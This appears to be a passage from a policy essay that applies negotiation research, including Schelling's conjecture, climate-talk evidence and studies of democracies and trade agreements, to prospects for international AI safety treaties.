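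Humphreys finds that negotiators benefit when their own side is united on issues where the two negotiators agree and divided on issues where they disagree. Suppose the American and European negotiators both want to share reports of AI incidents but disagree about duties on companies. By this reasoning, the American negotiator would do best with a Congress united on sharing reports and split over company duties, presumably because some group whose approval she needs would then oppose any concession on duties.

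Looking tough does not always help a leader negotiate before an election. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models a contest between hawks and doves in which hawks can renegotiate an agreement more effectively because their threat to walk away is believable. If voters choose candidates based on how they expect them to act after the election, this advantage can lead a hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries. In extreme cases, a hawk accepts a worse deal than a dove would. A leader's reputation for toughness on China therefore does not reliably indicate whether a deal on AI is possible before an election.

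Evidence from real negotiations is less direct, because researchers can rarely observe a win-set. Weiler's results fit poorly with a simple version of the conjecture. Countries with a larger share of the world's emissions, whose industries had most to lose, got less of what they wanted once he accounted for economic power. Hard tactics did not improve countries' results. Soft tactics, such as proposing compromises, seemed to help on issues a country cared about a great deal.

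His strongest finding was that countries with more extreme positions tended to be less successful. The United States had the second most extreme positions on average and one of the lowest success scores. But this result follows partly from how he measured success. He defined an extreme position as one far from the average, so if a compromise ends up near the average, a country with an extreme position will be far from the outcome and so score low.

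The measure can also count a successful bluff as a failure. Suppose a country wants 60 and would get 50 if it asked for 60. It demands 90 instead and gets 55. The outcome is now 5 points from what the country wants instead of 10, but a researcher who believes the stated demand will record a distance of 35. Researchers can't tell this case from a real defeat unless they know the delegation's instructions.

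Outcomes also depend on who runs the talks. Governments failed to agree in Copenhagen but succeeded in Cancún a year later, although their power and interests had hardly changed. *The ‘power of process’*, which draws on 55 interviews and observation of the talks, attributes much of the difference to how the hosts and the United Nations managed the negotiations. A researcher who judged governments' positions only by the results would wrongly conclude that they had softened between the two summits. It is just as easy to make this mistake with the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi.

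### Democracies and trade agreements

Research on trade finds that democracies sign more agreements than autocracies, which suggests that domestic constraints do not make agreement much harder. In *Why Democracies Cooperate More*, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff studied which pairs of countries agreed to lower trade barriers after the Second World War. After accounting for other political and economic differences, they found that two democracies were about twice as likely to do so as a democracy and an autocracy, and about four times as likely as two autocracies.

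Their explanation is that an agreement brings a leader political benefits at home, which matter most to leaders whom voters can remove. The estimate doesn't test Schelling's conjecture, because it measures whether countries signed, not which got better terms. It also doesn't prove that elections were the cause, since pairs of democracies may share habits of cooperation that are hard to measure.

In an earlier paper, *Free to Trade*, Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff (2000) used a mathematical model to argue that two democracies set lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do, because their legislatures must ratify the deal. Roughly, each legislature refuses to open its country's market unless the other country does the same. A legislature's veto can therefore increase cooperation if the legislature demands a concession that benefits both countries.

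Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, found a problem in that analysis. Whether two democracies end up with lower barriers depends on what the decision makers want, so knowing that a legislature has a veto is not enough to predict the result. This criticism also applies to AI. The two-thirds rule now makes a treaty so difficult, but a Congress that wanted strict safety rules could use the same rule to push American negotiators towards a stronger treaty.

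Trade agreements also have domestic business support that AI safety agreements mostly lack, because exporters gain from lower barriers abroad. AI developers may gain from common testing standards, but they would find most obligations costly, and the public that benefits from fewer accidents is harder to organise. Democracies may therefore agree on AI less readily than the trade results suggest.

The 2015 Paris Agreement is the climate case closest to the AI treaty talks. American negotiators could not promise the Senate's support, so they sought an agreement without legally binding emission targets, which President Obama could join without a Senate vote. Other governments accepted this, much as they later accepted weaker duties on companies in the Council of Europe treaty. The need to avoid the Senate shaped the terms, as Schelling would expect, but it also made the agreement easy to abandon,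 and Trump has twice begun withdrawing the United States from it.

Schelling's conjecture should hold best in AI talks where outsiders can check the domestic constraint, as they could with the EU's treaty rules on national security. It should be much less reliable for China, whose internal approvals are mostly secret, and for any government that says its AI companies would not cooperate. AI also develops quickly, and a legislature's limit helps in bargaining only while it lasts. One serious AI accident during two years of talks could change what legislators will accept.
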